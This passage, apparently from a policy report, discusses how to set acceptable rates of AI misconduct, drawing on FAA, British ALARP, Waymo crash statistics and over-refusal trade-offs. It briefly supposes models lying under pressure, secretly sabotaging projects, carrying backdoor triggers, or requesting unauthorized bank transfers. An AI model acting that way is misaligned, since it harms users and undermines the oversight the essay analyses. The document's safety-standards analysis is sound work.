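Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all had safety frameworks in force in November 2025 (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Such frameworks mostly set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A template from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, also focuses on capabilities. In its example for cyberattacks, a model falls in the unacceptable tier if it can carry out sophisticated attacks by itself, however likely it is to do so.

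xAI's framework of August 2025 did include a number for misconduct. It allowed the company to deploy a model that was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure. That is a very weak limit, and it applies to a set of test prompts, not to ordinary use. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, as mentioned earlier, gave its headline judgments in words such as "very unlikely". The FAA also uses words, but it ties each to a range of numbers, so "extremely improbable" means about one in a billion per flight hour. None of these AI documents sets a maximum rate for misaligned conduct in ordinary use.

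### A fixed maximum rate

The simplest standard is a maximum rate for each kind of failure, set before testing so that a developer can't adjust it to fit the results. The number is hard to choose because a limit that keeps the risk to each user low may still allow many deaths across all users.

Suppose 100 million people each use a model ten times a day. The British limit for the public is a yearly risk of death of one in 10,000, which would allow one fatal error in about 36 million uses, or about 10,000 deaths a year. Even the "broadly acceptable" risk of one in a million would mean 100 deaths a year. A product used this widely therefore needs a limit on total harm as well as on each person's risk.

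A fixed limit also has to apply to all types of failure combined. If a developer allows one catastrophe in a trillion uses for each of 100 types, the combined limit is one in 10 billion. The Concorde regulators avoided this problem by dividing their total limit among the types of failure, but they knew roughly how many types there were.

### No worse than a competent human

Another standard is the failure rate of the people who would otherwise do the work. This comparison is possible for driverless cars. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

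The human figure includes a correction for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without it, the reduction would be about 74%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the correction. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, over about 50 million driverless miles.

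The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out two limits of the IIHS study. Waymo's cars did not use freeways during the study period, and they often drive empty, so there are fewer people to injure. Waymo's own comparison excludes freeways from the human figures. It also found 82% fewer crashes in which any airbag inflated, and airbags inflate whether or not the car has passengers.

The comparison works because a mile is the same unit for human and automated drivers and because injury crashes are common enough to count. Even so, IIHS had to sort through crash reports by hand. Only 22% of 736 reported crashes involving several companies' automated cars were serious enough that a person would probably have reported them to the police. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because the other companies don't publish their mileage. AI developers create the same problem when they report incidents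 but not the number of uses.

Deaths are still too rare to compare Waymo's death rate with that of human drivers. If human drivers are involved in one fatal crash per 100 million miles, an equally dangerous fleet would have about a 7% chance of driving 271 million miles without one. Even no fatal crashes over that distance would therefore be only moderate evidence that a fleet was safer than human drivers.

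A comparison with humans also has to specify which humans. Waymo's main comparison is with all local drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. A sober driver watching the road would be a better example of a *competent* human, but nobody records how many miles such people drive. Before releasing new software, Waymo separately assesses whether its cars are safe enough.

A language model's error rate can be compared fairly with people's on tasks such as processing refunds, where both can handle the same cases and a judge can count the errors. Nobody has comparable figures for how often an employee would secretly sabotage a project. Even if the rates were equal, the model might pose a greater risk, because a trigger in a widely used model can affect every copy at once, while a dishonest employee affects one office.

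### As low as reasonably practicable

The British standard for the middle region of risk requires a company to adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The standard does not set a single cutoff. In the first example, mild errors cost about \$18 million a year. A measure that halved them would save about \$9 million a year, so the company would have to adopt it if it cost \$1 million but not if it cost \$1 billion.

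This standard suits frequent failures because a company can often show that a measure lowers the misbehavior rate without knowing the original rate. For catastrophes, however, the value of a measure depends on that unknown rate. Suppose a safeguard costs \$100 million a year and halves the risk of the \$10 billion catastrophe. If the current rate is one in a trillion uses, the safeguard saves an average of \$1.8 billion a year and is clearly worth having. If the rate is one in a quadrillion, it saves \$1.8 million a year and its cost may be grossly disproportionate. A company could not determine which of these rates it faces even from three billion samples without a failure.

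A developer could use that uncertainty to argue against almost any expensive safeguard. The British scheme partly prevents this by setting a fixed upper limit that applies regardless of the cost of meeting it.

### Never, for certain acts

Although some acts seem too grave to permit at any rate, requiring their probability to be zero would exclude every model under plain sampling. Treating any increase in the risk of such acts as worse than any loss of benefits would also rule out releasing any model.

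"Never" is more useful as a rule for the system around the model than for the model itself. The FAA tells aircraft designers to assume that any single part will fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and to make sure the failure won't be catastrophic. The equivalent for an AI system is to assume that the model will sometimes produce the worst possible response, and to design the system so that no single response can cause a disaster.

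Suppose an agent can request a large bank transfer, but the bank's software requires a signature made with a key that the agent can't reach. Whether the agent's probability of making the request is one in a million or one in ten, the transfer won't happen without the signature, provided that the software works and the key stays secret. The remaining risk comes from the software, the key and the person who signs. Engineers know far more about testing the first two than about testing a language model, but a tired person may approve a request without checking it.

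This approach can't protect against responses that are harmful as soon as someone reads them, such as instructions for making a biological weapon. A filter can block many of these but will miss some, so here too "never" means a very low maximum rate.

### The cost of refusing too much

A model that refuses every request would pass any limit on harmful responses, but it would be too cautious. A safety standard therefore also needs to measure how often the model refuses harmless requests, especially those that resemble dangerous ones.

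Suppose a new filter cuts harmful responses from ten per million uses to one per million, but also blocks 1% of harmless requests. At a billion uses a day, it prevents 9,000 harmful responses and blocks about 10 million harmless requests. The filter is worthwhile only if the average harmful response does at least about 1,100 times as much damage as the average wrongful refusal. Bomb-making instructions easily meet that threshold, but a rude joke does not. A wrongful refusal can also be serious, such as when someone asks what to do about an overdose.

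The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* recognizes that safeguards can limit useful abilities, and it encourages companies to develop targeted ones, such as safeguards that reduce biological risks without unduly limiting medical uses. Delay can also lead to deaths. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study that found that releasing driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than people could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This argument is strong when each failure is limited and engineers can learn from it, but much weaker for a model that might cause an irreversible catastrophe, because the lessons from the first failure would come too late to prevent it.
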